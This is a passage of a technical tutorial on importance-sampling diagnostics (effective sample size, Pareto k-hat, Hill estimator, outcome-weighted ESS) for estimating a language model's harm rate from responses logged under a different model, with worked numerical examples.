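The last column gives a bare minimum. At 2,000 tokens, allowing for one standard deviation of spread raises the figure from 22,000 to about 1.9 million, still far below 490 million. The variance is so large because of enormous weights that almost never occur, and an estimate can usually be accurate without them.

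Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the gap with coin tosses, which resemble a very simple language model that chooses between two words at each step. Suppose the sampling policy picks the first word 50% of the time and the target policy picks it 70% of the time. For 100 choices, their formula based on the KL divergence gives about 3,700 samples, and the one based on the variance gives about 2.8 million. Both numbers grow exponentially with the number of choices.

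The true variance is therefore too pessimistic a guide. Chatterjee and Diaconis also argue that the variance estimated from the sample is too optimistic. Practitioners often stop sampling once the estimated variance is below some tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance is very likely to have fallen below it at least once. This size is the same for every target, sampling policy and suitably scaled outcome. But the sample size needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large, so this rule must sometimes stop sampling too early. The guaranteed size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is an objection in principle. In their simulations of the coin example, however, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small over up to a million draws while the actual error was much larger.

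They have not proved that self-normalised diagnostics, such as the ESS, fail in the same way, but the numbered plans show that the ESS can. They also expect an estimate of the KL divergence to have the same weakness, since any diagnostic that is itself an importance sampling estimate will be unreliable exactly when importance sampling is. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from both the KL and the chi-squared divergence, but an evaluator must already know the divergences to use them.

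The KL rule can also suggest too small a sample. For the numbered plans, L is only 2.15, which suggests a sample of about nine. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the log-weights to cluster around their average. Here they fall into two groups far apart. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that covers such cases. The estimate converges to the truth if and only if the weight of a response drawn from the target becomes negligible compared with n. Since 30% of the new model's replies have a weight of 3,000, the log has to contain many more than 3,000 replies.

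For a rare harm, Beh and colleagues apply the condition to the target's harmful responses and divide their weights by the harm rate. In the earlier example, the target says "buffoon" once in 100,000 responses and "numbskull" once in a million. If the unsafe variant says "buffoon" once in a million responses, a "buffoon" response has a weight of 10. Dividing that by the total insult rate of 0.000011 gives about 900,000, so the sample must be much larger than 900,000 even though nearly every response in it is an insult. The same work also implies a simpler requirement, that the expected number of harmful responses in the sample must grow without limit. This rules out any scheme that makes the harm rarer as fast as it adds samples.

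### Other summaries of the same weights

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest accepting a sample when the largest weight's share of the total averages less than 1%. For the ten responses, the share is 82%. If the largest share is m, the ESS from Kish's formula lies between 1/m and 1/m², so a largest share of 1% guarantees an ESS of at least 100.

Another alternative comes from information theory. The entropy of the normalised weights measures how evenly they are spread, and its exponential, the perplexity, is again a number between 1 and n. Martino and Elvira show that these measures belong to one family, which Huggins and Roy had studied earlier. Write v for the normalised weights, which sum to 1:

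$$n_\beta=\Big(\sum_i v_i^{\beta}\Big)^{1/(1-\beta)}.$$

Setting β to 2 gives Kish's formula. As β approaches 1, the result approaches the perplexity, and as β grows without limit, it approaches 1 divided by the largest share. Higher values of β emphasize the largest weights more and so give lower effective sample sizes.

| Measure | Ten responses | 1,000 replies, no plan | 1,000 replies, one plan |
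|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.4 | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| Kish's ESS | 1.5 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 1 / largest share | 1.2 | 1,000 | 1.2 |

Martino and Elvira compared the family with the true ESS in two simulated settings, and values of β above 2 came closer to it than Kish's formula did. That is a reason to report the largest share alongside the ESS, and doing so takes no extra work. But the middle column shows that the choice of β makes no difference when the sample has missed the important responses, because every measure in the family is at its maximum when the weights are equal.

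Chatterjee and Diaconis partly avoid this by averaging the largest share over many repeated samples. If an evaluator drew many batches of 1,000 replies from the old model, about one batch in ten would contain a plan, and the largest share would average about 8%, well above the 1% limit. This is practical when the proposal can generate new responses, but an evaluator with a single log has only one batch. Averaging also fails when the region is rare enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample to their own test in which the target puts half of its probability on one of N outcomes, where N is very large, and the sampling policy gives all N equal probability. Until the sample size approaches N, the largest share is nearly always tiny and the estimate is nearly always wrong.

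### Why evaluators still compute it

The ESS formula omits the outcome, which Elvira et al. count among its flaws, but this omission also makes the ESS useful because an evaluator can compute it without labels. For example, an evaluator with 50,000 logged responses and ten candidate models can score the log under each candidate and compute all ten ESS values before paying for any human ratings. If nine candidates have an ESS of 3 and one has an ESS of 8,000, reweighting is a realistic option only for the last.

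For a mean reward estimated from logged data, a very low ESS usually means the estimate is unreliable, because rewards come from every kind of response and the exception for a well-aimed proposal doesn't apply. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem with Microsoft's support assistant, whose old system usually took its preferred action and occasionally explored by choosing uniformly among all the options. The paper illustrates the effect with a hypothetical system of this kind that has 20 options and explores 10% of the time, so each unpreferred action has a probability of 0.5%. If a new policy agreed with the old one only half the time, the logged cases where exploration happened to choose the new policy's action would get weights of 200, and the ESS would be about 1% of the log.

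The problem was that the system was as likely to try an implausible answer, which no sensible new policy would choose, as a plausible one. The team changed the system to explore mainly among plausible answers, and later estimates had much narrower intervals. Karampatziakis and colleagues also found that training new policies to stay closer to the logging policy could raise the ESS fivefold with little effect on the mean reward.

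A falling ESS can be informative even when its exact value is unreliable. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on maths problems, using responses generated by versions of the model up to ten updates old. The ESS fell before the model's accuracy collapsed. They note that the usual interpretation of the ESS requires the weights to be only weakly correlated with the quantity being averaged, the same assumption Kong made when he dropped the covariance.

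These uses rely on low values of the effective sample size. A high value is weak evidence that an estimate is reliable unless the average weight is also close to 1 and, for a harm rate, the sample includes a reasonable number of harmful responses.

### The 10% rule

A popular cutoff for the ESS is 10% of n. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) applies it to treatment policies that an algorithm learned from a Korean stroke registry. Reweighting the records of 44,894 patients to match a learned policy gave an ESS of 93.6, or 0.21% of n. Rhee describes 10% as a commonly recommended threshold, notes that the result is 48 times too low, and relies on fitted Q-evaluation instead. The threshold is also the second step of a six-step checklist that Rhee proposes for clinical studies.

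Rhee's source for the 10% threshold is Kang and Schafer's *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008), a paper about estimating averages when some of the data are missing. Its section on weighting by inverse probabilities, where such a rule would belong, doesn't mention the effective sample size or a 10% cutoff. The section does support Rhee's caution. Kang and Schafer warn that a few enormous weights can make an estimate erratic, and that a good analyst wouldn't use the simple weighted estimate if the weights were too extreme, but they don't define "too extreme". The section's only rule of thumb is about bias, which they say begins to spoil confidence intervals when it exceeds about 40% of the estimate's standard deviation.

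Zenati and colleagues instead reject an estimate when the ESS is below 1% of n, a limit they attribute to Owen. They tried a range of cutoffs on synthetic data where they knew which policies were better than the logging policy. Very low cutoffs rejected nothing, and high ones rejected real improvements. With a 1% cutoff and self-normalised estimates, their procedure wrongly approved none of 2,000 policies close to the logging policy and wrongly rejected ten. This is decent evidence for a 1% cutoff in a problem with a single numerical action, but weak evidence for using it with responses of several hundred tokens.

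No fixed percentage works in every case, because precision depends on the ESS itself and not on its ratio to n. An evaluator who expects a harm rate of around 20% and wants a standard error of two percentage points needs an ESS of about 400, which is 40% of a log of 1,000 responses but only 0.4% of a log of 100,000. It is better to calculate the ESS needed for the required precision and treat it as a minimum, since the calculation assumes that the weights are unrelated to the harm. A percentage is still useful for judging how different the two models are.

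By this standard, an ESS of 93.6 can still give a rough answer, as a poll of 94 people would. The largest weight in Rhee's study, 9.8 × 10¹⁴, is more alarming. With an ESS of 93.6, no single weight can have more than about 10% of the total. If both figures describe the same raw weights, the average weight must have been at least 200 billion, when it should have been near 1. Because weights are never negative, correct ones would have an average that high in fewer than one in 200 billion samples. The probabilities used to compute these weights were almost certainly wrong, and adding more patients would not have corrected them.

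## Fitting the tail of the weights with Pareto k-hat

Kish's formula uses only the weights in the sample, so it doesn't account for the larger ones that a bigger sample would contain. Pareto k-hat is an estimate of how slowly weights become rarer as they get larger. Weights much larger than those in the sample contribute little to the total if this drop-off is fast, but may account for a large part of it if the drop-off is slow.

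*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard procedure. The paper revises a preprint of the same title by Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017). The procedure was developed for Bayesian statistics, where the draws are parameter values rather than responses, but the calculation needs only the weights. The paper's formulas use S for the number of draws, which is n here.

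### The shape of the tail

Take a threshold u and consider only the weights above it. In a power law, the simplest kind of heavy tail, the chance that a weight above u is also above 2u is the same wherever u lies. The shape k determines that chance, which is 1 in 16 when k is 0.25, 1 in 4 when k is 0.5 and 1 in 2 when k is 1. The generalised Pareto distribution extends this to tails that aren't exact power laws, by adding a scale σ:

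$$P(w>u+y\mid w>u)=\Big(1+\frac{k\,y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/k}.$$

As k approaches 0, the formula becomes an exponential decay. If k is negative, the tail stops at a largest possible weight.

In the 1970s, Pickands and, separately, Balkema and de Haan proved that this formula describes the upper tail of most textbook distributions, and that the fit improves as the threshold rises. Their theorem is the counterpart for extreme values of the central limit theorem. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst usually can't verify the theorem's conditions for a given set of weights, and they treat those conditions as a working assumption.

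The expected value of the weight raised to the power m is finite only if k is below 1/m, a property that *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) applies to the ratios used in training. Three values of k therefore matter in theory:

- Below 1/3, the third moment is finite. The average weight is close to normally distributed even in fairly small samples, so ordinary confidence intervals work well.
- Below 1/2, the variance is finite and the central limit theorem still holds, though it may need a larger sample.
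- Between 1/2 and 1, the variance is infinite but the mean exists. The average still converges, but more slowly than the usual one over the square root of n.
- At 1 or above, the mean doesn't exist, and collecting more data doesn't help.

Correct importance weights have an expected value of 1, so their true k is always below 1. The estimate, k-hat, can still exceed 1, which means the sample looks like one from a distribution with no mean.

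### The procedure

1. Sort the raw weights. Multiplying them all by a constant changes σ but not k, so weights divided by the largest one will do.
2. Take the M largest, where M is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n, rounded down. The next largest weight is the threshold u. With 10,000 responses, M is 300.
3. Subtract u from each of the M weights and fit k and σ to the excesses, using a method that Zhang and Stephens published in 2009.
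4. Pull the estimate towards 0.5, as if ten extra tail weights had supported that value:
$$\hat k\;\leftarrow\;\frac{M\hat k+10\times 0.5}{M+10}.$$
5. Replace the M largest weights, in order, with the values that the fitted distribution would typically produce at each rank. For rank z, counting up from 1 to M, the new weight is
$$u+\frac{\hat\sigma}{\hat k}\left[\Big(1-\frac{z-\tfrac12}{M}\Big)^{-\hat k}-1\right].$$
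6. Cap each new weight at the largest raw weight.
7. Warn the user if k-hat is above the threshold for that sample size.

The Zhang and Stephens method is fast because it searches over only one number, b = k/σ. For any b, the best-fitting k is the average of log(1 + b·y) over the M excesses y. The method averages a grid of b values, weighting each by its likelihood and a weak prior taken from the data, and calculates k from the result. Vehtari and colleagues preferred it to maximum likelihood because it has less bias and makes better use of the data. They chose the rule for M by experiment and found that its exact form made little difference.

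Steps 5 and 6, called Pareto smoothing, change the estimate itself. An evaluator can skip them and report k-hat alone, but the usual warning level of 0.7 was set for smoothed weights. Without smoothing, errors are already noticeably larger when k is near 0.5.

### An exact case

Suppose the sampling distribution is exponential with rate 1 and the target is exponential with rate 1/3, so the target produces large values of x much more often. The weight is

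$$w(x)=\frac{\tfrac13 e^{-x/3}}{e^{-x}}=\tfrac13\,e^{2x/3},\qquad P(w>t)=(3t)^{-3/2}\ \text{ for } t\ge\tfrac13.$$

This is an exact power law with 1/k equal to 3/2, so k is 2/3. The weights have a mean of 1, as they should, but their variance is infinite. The preprint's captions describe the parameters 1 and 1/3 as rates, but they are means. If they were rates, the weights could not exceed 3 and their variance would be finite.

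In a sample of 1,000, about one weight exceeds 33, yet weights above 33 make up 10% of the expected total. The average weight is therefore usually somewhat too low, but occasionally one enormous weight makes it far too high. More data helps slowly, and with 10,000 draws, weights above the typical largest one still make up 4.6% of the expected total.

Smoothing mainly limits the damage from enormous weights. In nine out of ten samples of 10,000, the largest raw weight is between 74 and about 1,100. A weight of 1,100 would be roughly a tenth of the total weight. If the fit recovers k and σ exactly, the smoothed value at the top rank is about 246, or less if the cap applies. This is possible because the other 299 large weights together indicate how large the largest weight would typically be.

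Vehtari and colleagues simulated this case 100 times. The unsmoothed average still made large jumps after 100,000 draws, while the smoothed one was much more stable. They also tried truncation, which caps large weights at a limit that depends on the sample size. Smoothing had less bias than truncation but slightly more variance.

### Thresholds and sample sizes

The preprint warned at 0.7 whatever the sample size. The published version replaces this with a stricter limit for small samples:

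$$\hat k>\min\!\Big(1-\frac{1}{\log_{10}n},\;0.7\Big).$$

The first term comes from a rule that the minimum sample size n for an error of roughly 10% is about $10^{1/(1-k)}$. Solving for k gives the threshold. If the weights follow an exact power law, the share of the expected total that lies beyond the typical largest weight is $n^{k-1}$, which falls to 10% at this minimum sample size.

| Responses n | Tail weights M | 1 − 1/log₁₀ n | Warn above | Minimum sample at that k-hat |
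|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 2,200 |

The limit of 0.7 has a separate justification. Smoothing reduces variance but adds bias, and when k-hat is above about 0.7, bias makes up most of the error, however large the sample. The standard error reflects only the variance, so it becomes too small. A sample of 100,000 with a k-hat of 0.78 might give a fairly accurate estimate, but the evaluator could not reliably tell how accurate. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses the same combined rule, in which the 0.7 limit applies to samples larger than about 2,200.

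The efficiency of importance sampling falls steeply as k rises. The approximate ESS in the next table comes from another rule by Vehtari and colleagues, n divided by $10^{k/(1-k)}$, which they describe as optimistic.

| k | Minimum sample | Approximate ESS of 10,000 responses | Increase in n needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 | about 5 times |
| 0.6 | 320 | 320 | 6 times |
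| 0.7 | 2,200 | 46 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 1 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 10 billion | below 1 | 1,000 times |

An estimate can pass the test and still be imprecise. Together, the two rules imply that a sample exactly at the limit of 1 − 1/log₁₀ n has an approximate ESS of 10, whatever its size. For a harm rate of 20%, the standard error would then be nearly 13 percentage points.

### How well the thresholds predict error

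Vehtari and colleagues tested the rules on exponential distributions like those above, varying the gap between the target and the sampling distribution. With 100,000 draws, the average k-hat values for six such pairs were 0.23, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.90, which match the true values to two decimal places. They then used 10,000 simulations to measure how many draws the smoothed average needed for a root mean square error of 0.05. The results closely followed their formula, which gives 400 draws at a k of 0.5, about 22,000 at 0.7 and 3.2 million at 0.8.

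The error fell more and more slowly with sample size as k rose, with no abrupt change at 0.5, where the variance becomes infinite. They therefore recommend looking at the value of k-hat itself, whereas earlier authors had tested only whether the variance was finite.

These weights were exact power laws, which suits the method. Leave-one-out cross-validation was a harder test. It estimates how well a model would predict each data point if fitted without that point, and reweighting the draws from the full fit avoids refitting the model hundreds of times. Vehtari and colleagues did this for 105 proteins measured in 283 breast tumours, then refitted the models to check the answers. The standard errors were accurate when k-hat was below 0.7 and too small when it was above. Of nearly 30,000 omitted points, 352 had a k-hat above 0.7 under a model that assumed normal errors, compared with only 53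 under a model that tolerated outliers.

A more recent paper, *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (Vehtari and Bockting, 2026), supports the limit. They made 100 runs on each of 37 combinations of models and datasets, and found the smoothed estimates trustworthy only when every k-hat was below 0.7. Vehtari co-wrote both this study and the earlier one. Both concern Bayesian models, so they are weaker evidence about text.

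Tan, Walker and Everitt (2026), in *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo*, are less positive. Sequential Monte Carlo moves a set of draws towards the target through a series of intermediate distributions, reweighting at each step. When they let the steps grow until k-hat reached 0.7, the results were generally poor, with large second-moment errors in two of three examples. Smoothing improved the results only slightly. This fits the tables above, because a k-hat of 0.7 usually goes with a very small ESS. Estimates become unusable at that value, so an evaluator who can choose the sampling policy should aim for a k-hat well below it.

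### Weights that have an upper limit

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length, so it can produce only finitely many responses. If the sampling policy can produce every response the target policy can, the weights have a maximum. All their moments are then finite, and the true k, in the limit of an infinite sample, can't be positive.

But the upper limit on the weights can be far above any weight in the sample. If no token ratio exceeds 2, the weight of a 500-token response can still be as high as 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. In the model from the ESS calculations, the log-ratio of each token has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the log of the sequence weight is roughly normal, so the largest of 10,000 weights is typically around 340. At that scale the limit makes no difference, and the average behaves as if the weights had no limit.

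Vehtari and colleagues give an example with a normal target and a sampling distribution with heavier tails, which guarantees that the weights have a maximum. This works well in one dimension, but with 1,024 dimensions the maximum is about 2 × 10⁷⁷, and no sampled weight comes near it. With 10,000 draws, k-hat passed 0.7 as they added dimensions, and by 128 dimensions only a few draws had any practical weight. At 512 dimensions, the error fell in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it would take 16 times as many draws. Adding a token to a response has much the same effect as adding a dimension in this example.

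If the sample gets close to the maximum weight, k-hat falls. In a one-dimensional example with a nearby maximum, k-hat was 0.64 with 100 draws, almost the same as for a pair of normal distributions whose weights have no maximum. With 100,000 draws it was −0.28, while k-hat for the normal pair stayed at 0.66.

Weights with a normal logarithm, as in the token model, have a true k of 0 even without a maximum. A generalised Pareto fit to the largest 300 of 10,000 nevertheless gives clearly positive values, which grow with the length of the response:

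| Tokens | ESS/n | k from the Pareto fit | Hill estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 0.67% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045% | 1.0 | 1.2 |

At 500 tokens, k is right at the warning level for a sample of 10,000 responses. With a million responses, the fit would use a more extreme part of the tail, but k would fall only to between 0.5 and 0.6. The k-hat of a language model's weights is best read as a description of the tail at one sample size, so evaluators should report n with it.

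Real token ratios may have heavier tails than this model predicts. Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on responses from an older copy of itself. A normal approximation predicted that the ESS of the token ratios would fall below half the sample size at step 14, but the tail was heavier than a normal distribution's and the ESS fell below that level at step 11.

### Small batches and repeated prompts

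k-hat is noisy because it is estimated from only M tail weights, not all n weights. For a maximum-likelihood fit, its standard error is approximately (1 + k)/√M. At a true k of 0.7, that is 0.38 for 100 responses, 0.18 for 1,000 and 0.10 for 10,000. Step 4 pulls the estimate towards 0.5. With 100 responses, the prior counts for a third of the estimate, which reduces the standard error to about 0.25. The pull has little effect at 10,000.

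As a result, k-hat often falls on the wrong side of the threshold. If the true k is 0.8, roughly a quarter of samples of 1,000 will have a k-hat below the threshold of 0.67, and nearly a fifth of samples of 10,000 will have one below 0.7. The pull towards 0.5 doesn't cause missed warnings at n = 100, because the threshold there is also 0.5 and the adjustment never moves an estimate across it. The grid in the Zhang and Stephens method also gives an approximate probability distribution for k, which is worth plotting when k-hat is near the threshold.

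Evaluation and training data often contain several responses to each prompt. Li and colleagues used 64 prompts with eight responses each at every training step. Eight responses give an M of 1, so the tail can't be fitted separately for each prompt. All 512 responses together give an M of 67 and a warning level of 0.63, but the pooled tail has two drawbacks.

The pooled fit describes the prompts on which the two models differ most, because those prompts supply the largest weights. This is appropriate for an unnormalised estimate over all the prompts. Like an overall ESS, though, the pooled fit gives little information about an estimate that self-normalises within each prompt.

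The other is that responses to the same prompt tend to have similar weights, so 67 tail weights from a dozen prompts contain less information than 67 from different prompts. Vehtari and colleagues correct for dependent draws by increasing M, but they designed the correction for Markov chains and their examples don't include grouped prompts. A more direct approach is to resample whole prompts with replacement a few hundred times, recompute k-hat each time and look at the spread. Counting how many different prompts the M largest weights came from is even easier.

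### Comparison with the Hill estimator and the ESS

The Hill estimator, published in 1975, is an older and simpler way to estimate k. It is the average log-ratio of the M largest weights to the threshold:

$$\hat k_{\text{Hill}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{w_i}{u}.$$

The Hill estimate uses the formula from the Zhang and Stephens method with b fixed at 1/u. Fixing b is correct if the tail is an exact power law, as in the exponential example, and the Hill estimate is then less noisy because it has only one number to fit. Otherwise it can be badly biased. In the table of token lengths, it is about 0.2 too high in every row, which makes the borderline case at 500 tokens look like a clear failure. Adding the same constant to every weight also changes the Hill estimate but not the Pareto fit. Since every log-ratio is positive, the Hill estimate can't be negative, so it can't show that the weights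 have an upper limit.

The ESS and k-hat usually agree, but either can signal a problem when the other does not. Suppose 4% of the logged replies were in French and the target always writes French. Of 10,000 logged replies, 400 have weights spread evenly between 22.5 and 27.5, and the rest have weights of practically zero. The ESS is about 400, which fails the 10% rule. But an even spread up to a maximum is a generalised Pareto distribution with a k of −1, so k-hat is far below any warning level. The low ESS is accurate and stable here, because the log provides about 400 usable French replies, and nothing in the weights suggests that a larger log would overturn the estimate.

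Now suppose that 9,700 of the 10,000 weights are 0.92 and the other 300 follow a power law with a k of 0.8, starting at 1 and reaching 96. K-hat is about 0.8, and the warning is justified even though the ESS looks adequate at about 3,500, or 35% of n. The ESS is this high only because the sample is too small to include many of the largest weights. A sample ten times as large from the same distribution would typically have an ESS of 11% of its size, and one a hundred times as large would typically have 3%.

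Tan and colleagues saw the first kind of disagreement in simulations. When the target was a much narrower version of the sampling distribution, k-hat was negative at every step size that practitioners would normally choose based on the ESS. They also found that the relationship between k-hat and the ESS depended on the distributions and the sample size, so there is no general conversion between them.

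### What k-hat can't detect

Chatterjee and Diaconis called for a diagnostic that isn't itself an importance sampling estimate, and Vehtari and colleagues offer k-hat as one. But k-hat still depends on the sample. Vehtari (2022) points out in *Pareto-k̂ as practical pre-asymptotic diagnostic of Monte Carlo estimates* that any estimate can use only what has been observed.

A high k-hat can therefore be a false alarm. Vehtari's example is a very heavy-tailed distribution cut off at 8,000. Until a sample includes values near the cut-off, it can't be distinguished from a sample from a distribution with no mean. Vehtari and Bockting add that when a heavy tail ends at an unknown point, k-hat can't be used to determine how large the error is. They cite cross-validation results that stayed close to the reference value even though k-hat was above 0.7.

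An analyst can also lower k-hat without improving the estimate. Moment matching, which shifts and rescales the draws to fit the target better, reduced k-hat in one reviewed study but didn't always make the estimate more accurate. Truncating the weights is a cruder way to lower k-hat because it removes the tail that k-hat is supposed to measure, so the fit should always use the raw weights.

The more dangerous error is a low k-hat from an incomplete sample. The generalised Pareto fit extrapolates from a tail that has already begun to appear. If a separate group of responses has large weights and none of them is in the log, as with the missing numbered plans, the fit has nothing to extrapolate from. K-hat fails for the same reason on Chatterjee and Diaconis's counterexample, in which half the target's probability is on one outcome among very many. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge this, but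 say they haven't seen it happen in any of their simulations or applications except with very small samples.

That experience is only partly reassuring for language models, because it comes mostly from smooth distributions over parameters, where moderately large weights give some warning of very large ones. Language model responses often fall into distinct types, such as refusing and complying. If the logged model almost always refused, the log may contain no borderline responses with intermediate weights. The average weight can still reveal that compliant responses are missing, but only if they are common under the target.

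## Checking the harm-rate estimate itself

Kish's formula and the usual k-hat depend only on the weights, so they give the same result whichever responses the judge labels harmful. They can therefore make a harm-rate estimate look more or less reliable than it is.

In the earlier example, the target is harmful in 1% of its responses and the logged model was harmful in 0.05%. A log of 10,000 responses has an ESS of 85% and an average weight of almost exactly 1, but it contains only about five harmful responses, each with a weight of 20. Each one adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimated harm rate, so the estimate would be 0.6% if the log happened to contain three and 1.6% if it contained eight.

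In Owen's software project example, the ESS is low but the estimate is good. After his first sampling distribution failed, he tried one that lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 samples, the ESS was 7,470, or 3.7% of n, which fails the 10% rule. The estimated probability of a late project was 0.000032, with a standard error of only about 1% of that value, and the estimate's variance was about 1,200 times lower than it would have been with plain sampling.

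### Checks that use the labels

The simplest check is to count the harmful responses in the sample. Five is too few for most purposes, whatever the ESS. The count is too optimistic if the harmful responses have very uneven weights, and Owen's ESS for a particular quantity corrects for this by replacing each weight with the weight times the size of the outcome:

$$n_f=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i|f_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2f_i^2}.$$

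Harmless responses drop out, so the result can't exceed the number of harmful ones. For the unnormalised estimate of a harm rate, it also gives the relative standard error directly:

$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{\hat\mu}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_f}-\frac{1}{n}}.$$

With five equally weighted harmful responses among 10,000, the relative standard error is 45%. If harmful responses are a small part of the sample, reducing this error to 20% requires an n_f of about 25, and reducing it to 10% requires about 100.

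n_f is a number of harmful responses, whereas Kish's ESS is a number of draws from the target. In Owen's project example, where late projects play the role of harmful responses, the two happen to be close. Kish's ESS is 7,470, and the standard error implies an n_f of about 7,600. But 7,470 plain draws would contain about 0.25 late projects on average, and seeing 7,600 late projects would take about 240 million plain draws.

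*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) adds a stricter version, which is 1 divided by the largest share of the total of w|f| that comes from any single response. For a harm rate, that share is the fraction of the estimate that comes from one harmful response. If it is large, someone should reread that response, because the whole estimate may depend on its label.

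A bad estimate can also pass these checks. In the example of ten logged responses with nine weights of 0.2 and one of 8.2, suppose the judge labels the nine low-weight responses harmful and the heavy one harmless. The estimated harm rate is 18% and n_f is 9, which implies a standard error of about 2 percentage points. But if the judge had labelled the heavy response harmful too, the estimate would have been 100%. Evaluators should therefore also compute n_f for the harmless responses, which is 1 in this example.

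For a mean reward, n_f depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Shifting a 1-to-5 rating scale so that it runs from −2 to 2 changes n_f but not the precision of a self-normalised estimate. Computing n_f from each reward's distance from the estimated mean avoids this problem.

### A rare harm and a proposal that finds it

Take again the harm that the target produces once in 10,000 responses and the proposal produces half the time. The proposal otherwise keeps the target's proportions, so the weights take only two values:

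$$w_{\text{harmful}}=\frac{0.0001}{0.5}=0.0002,\qquad w_{\text{harmless}}=\frac{0.9999}{0.5}=1.9998.$$

Kish's effective sample size (ESS) of 50% suggests that 500 samples from the proposal are as informative as 250 from the target, and 250 target samples would usually include no harmful ones.

The 500 samples contain about 250 harmful responses. The unnormalised estimate is 0.0002 times the harmful share of the sample, so its only uncertainty comes from that share. With n_f = 250, the relative standard error is √(1/250 − 1/500), or about 4.5%. Plain sampling has a relative standard error of about 1/√(0.0001n), so it needs about 5 million responses to match that precision.

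The self-normalised estimate is less precise because the number of harmless responses also varies. Its relative standard error is about 9%, which is close to the minimum of 2/√n. Owen notes that the best proposal for self-normalising produces the rare event half the time, as this proposal does.

Vehtari and colleagues give another outcome-specific ESS, which divides the variance of the outcome by the estimated variance of the self-normalised estimate. The result is the equivalent number of draws from the target, but their formula uses the outcome's variance in the unweighted sample. This causes little error when the sampling and target distributions are similar. In the rare-harm example, half the sample is harmful, so the unweighted variance is 0.25 and the formula gives about 3 billion. With the target's own variance, which is about 0.0001, it gives 1.25 million.

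If the proposal produces only harmful outputs, again in the target's proportions, Kish's ESS rises to 100%. The self-normalised estimate of the harm rate is then 100%, while the unnormalised estimate is exactly right.

| | Log with five harmful responses | Proposal harmful half the time | Proposal always harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |
| True harm rate | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
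| Kish's ESS | 85% | 50% | 100% |
| n_f | 5 | 250 | 500 |
| Relative error, unnormalised | 45% | 4.5% | 0 |
| Self-normalised estimate | about 1% | about 0.01% | 100% |

ESS behaves even more strangely when the proposal is harmful 99.99% of the time. About 95% of samples of 500 contain only harmful responses, and their ESS is 500. If a sample includes one harmless response, that response's weight of 9,999 reduces the ESS to about 1. The self-normalised estimate drops from 100% to 0.0005%, a twentieth of the true rate, while the unnormalised estimate changes by only 0.2%.

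Judge errors matter far more with a proposal like these than with plain sampling. In the sample of 500 from the proposal that produces harmful responses half the time, a harmless response has 10,000 times the weight of a harmful one. If the judge labels one harmless response harmful, that error adds 0.4 percentage points to an estimate that should be 0.01%. Kish's ESS doesn't change, but n_f falls from 250 to about 1, and the mislabelled response accounts for 98% of the estimate.

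### k-hat of weight times outcome

The product of weight and outcome can have a heavier tail than the weights if the outcome grows quickly, or a lighter tail if it shrinks quickly. Vehtari and colleagues therefore sometimes fit the Pareto tail to the product. If the outcome can be negative, they fit both tails and use the larger k-hat.

Harm labels cause a difficulty because most of them are 0. In the log with five harmful responses, the fit would use the 300 largest products, of which 295 are zero. For outcomes that can be zero, the 2017 preprint by Vehtari and colleagues replaces the product with

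$$\sqrt{1+f^2}\;w.$$

The variance of this quantity is finite only if w and wf both have finite variance. This condition suits the self-normalised estimate, which has the weighted outcomes wf in its numerator and the weights w in its denominator.

For a label of 0 or 1, though, the fix multiplies harmful weights by 1.41 and leaves the others unchanged. When harm is rare, the result is nearly the same as the ordinary k-hat, and we learn little from it about the harmful responses. For the unnormalised estimate, fitting the tail to the weights of the harmful responses alone is more useful. Leaving out the zeros doesn't change the shape of the upper tail. The number of harmful responses then replaces n in the rules for the tail size and the warning level. With 250 harmful responses, the fit uses the 47 largest weights and the warning level is 0.58. With five, the tail would contain only one weight,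 which is too few for a fit.

The two versions of k-hat can differ widely when the proposal is an unsafe variant of the target. The target mostly writes refusals and the proposal seldom does, so refusals have the largest weights and determine the ordinary k-hat. Suppose the ordinary k-hat is 0.9, while the harmful responses alone give 0.3. Refusals add nothing to the unnormalised estimate, so the 0.9 is no reason to reject that estimate. It is a valid concern for the self-normalised estimate, because the refusals' weights are included in the denominator.

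### Logs with no harmful output

If a log contains no harmful responses, n_f is undefined and the estimated harm rate is zero with a standard error of zero. The log still provides some information about the sampling policy's harm rate, r. The chance of no harm in 10,000 independent responses is (1 − r)^10,000, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.0003, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that r is below 0.0003.

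Carrying that over to the target takes a limit on the weights. If no response can have a weight above W, the target produces each harmful response at most W times as often as the sampling policy does:

$$\mu=\mathbb{E}_q[w f]\;\le\;W\,\mathbb{E}_q[f]\;=\;W r.$$

With a limit of 10, the target's harm rate is below 0.003.

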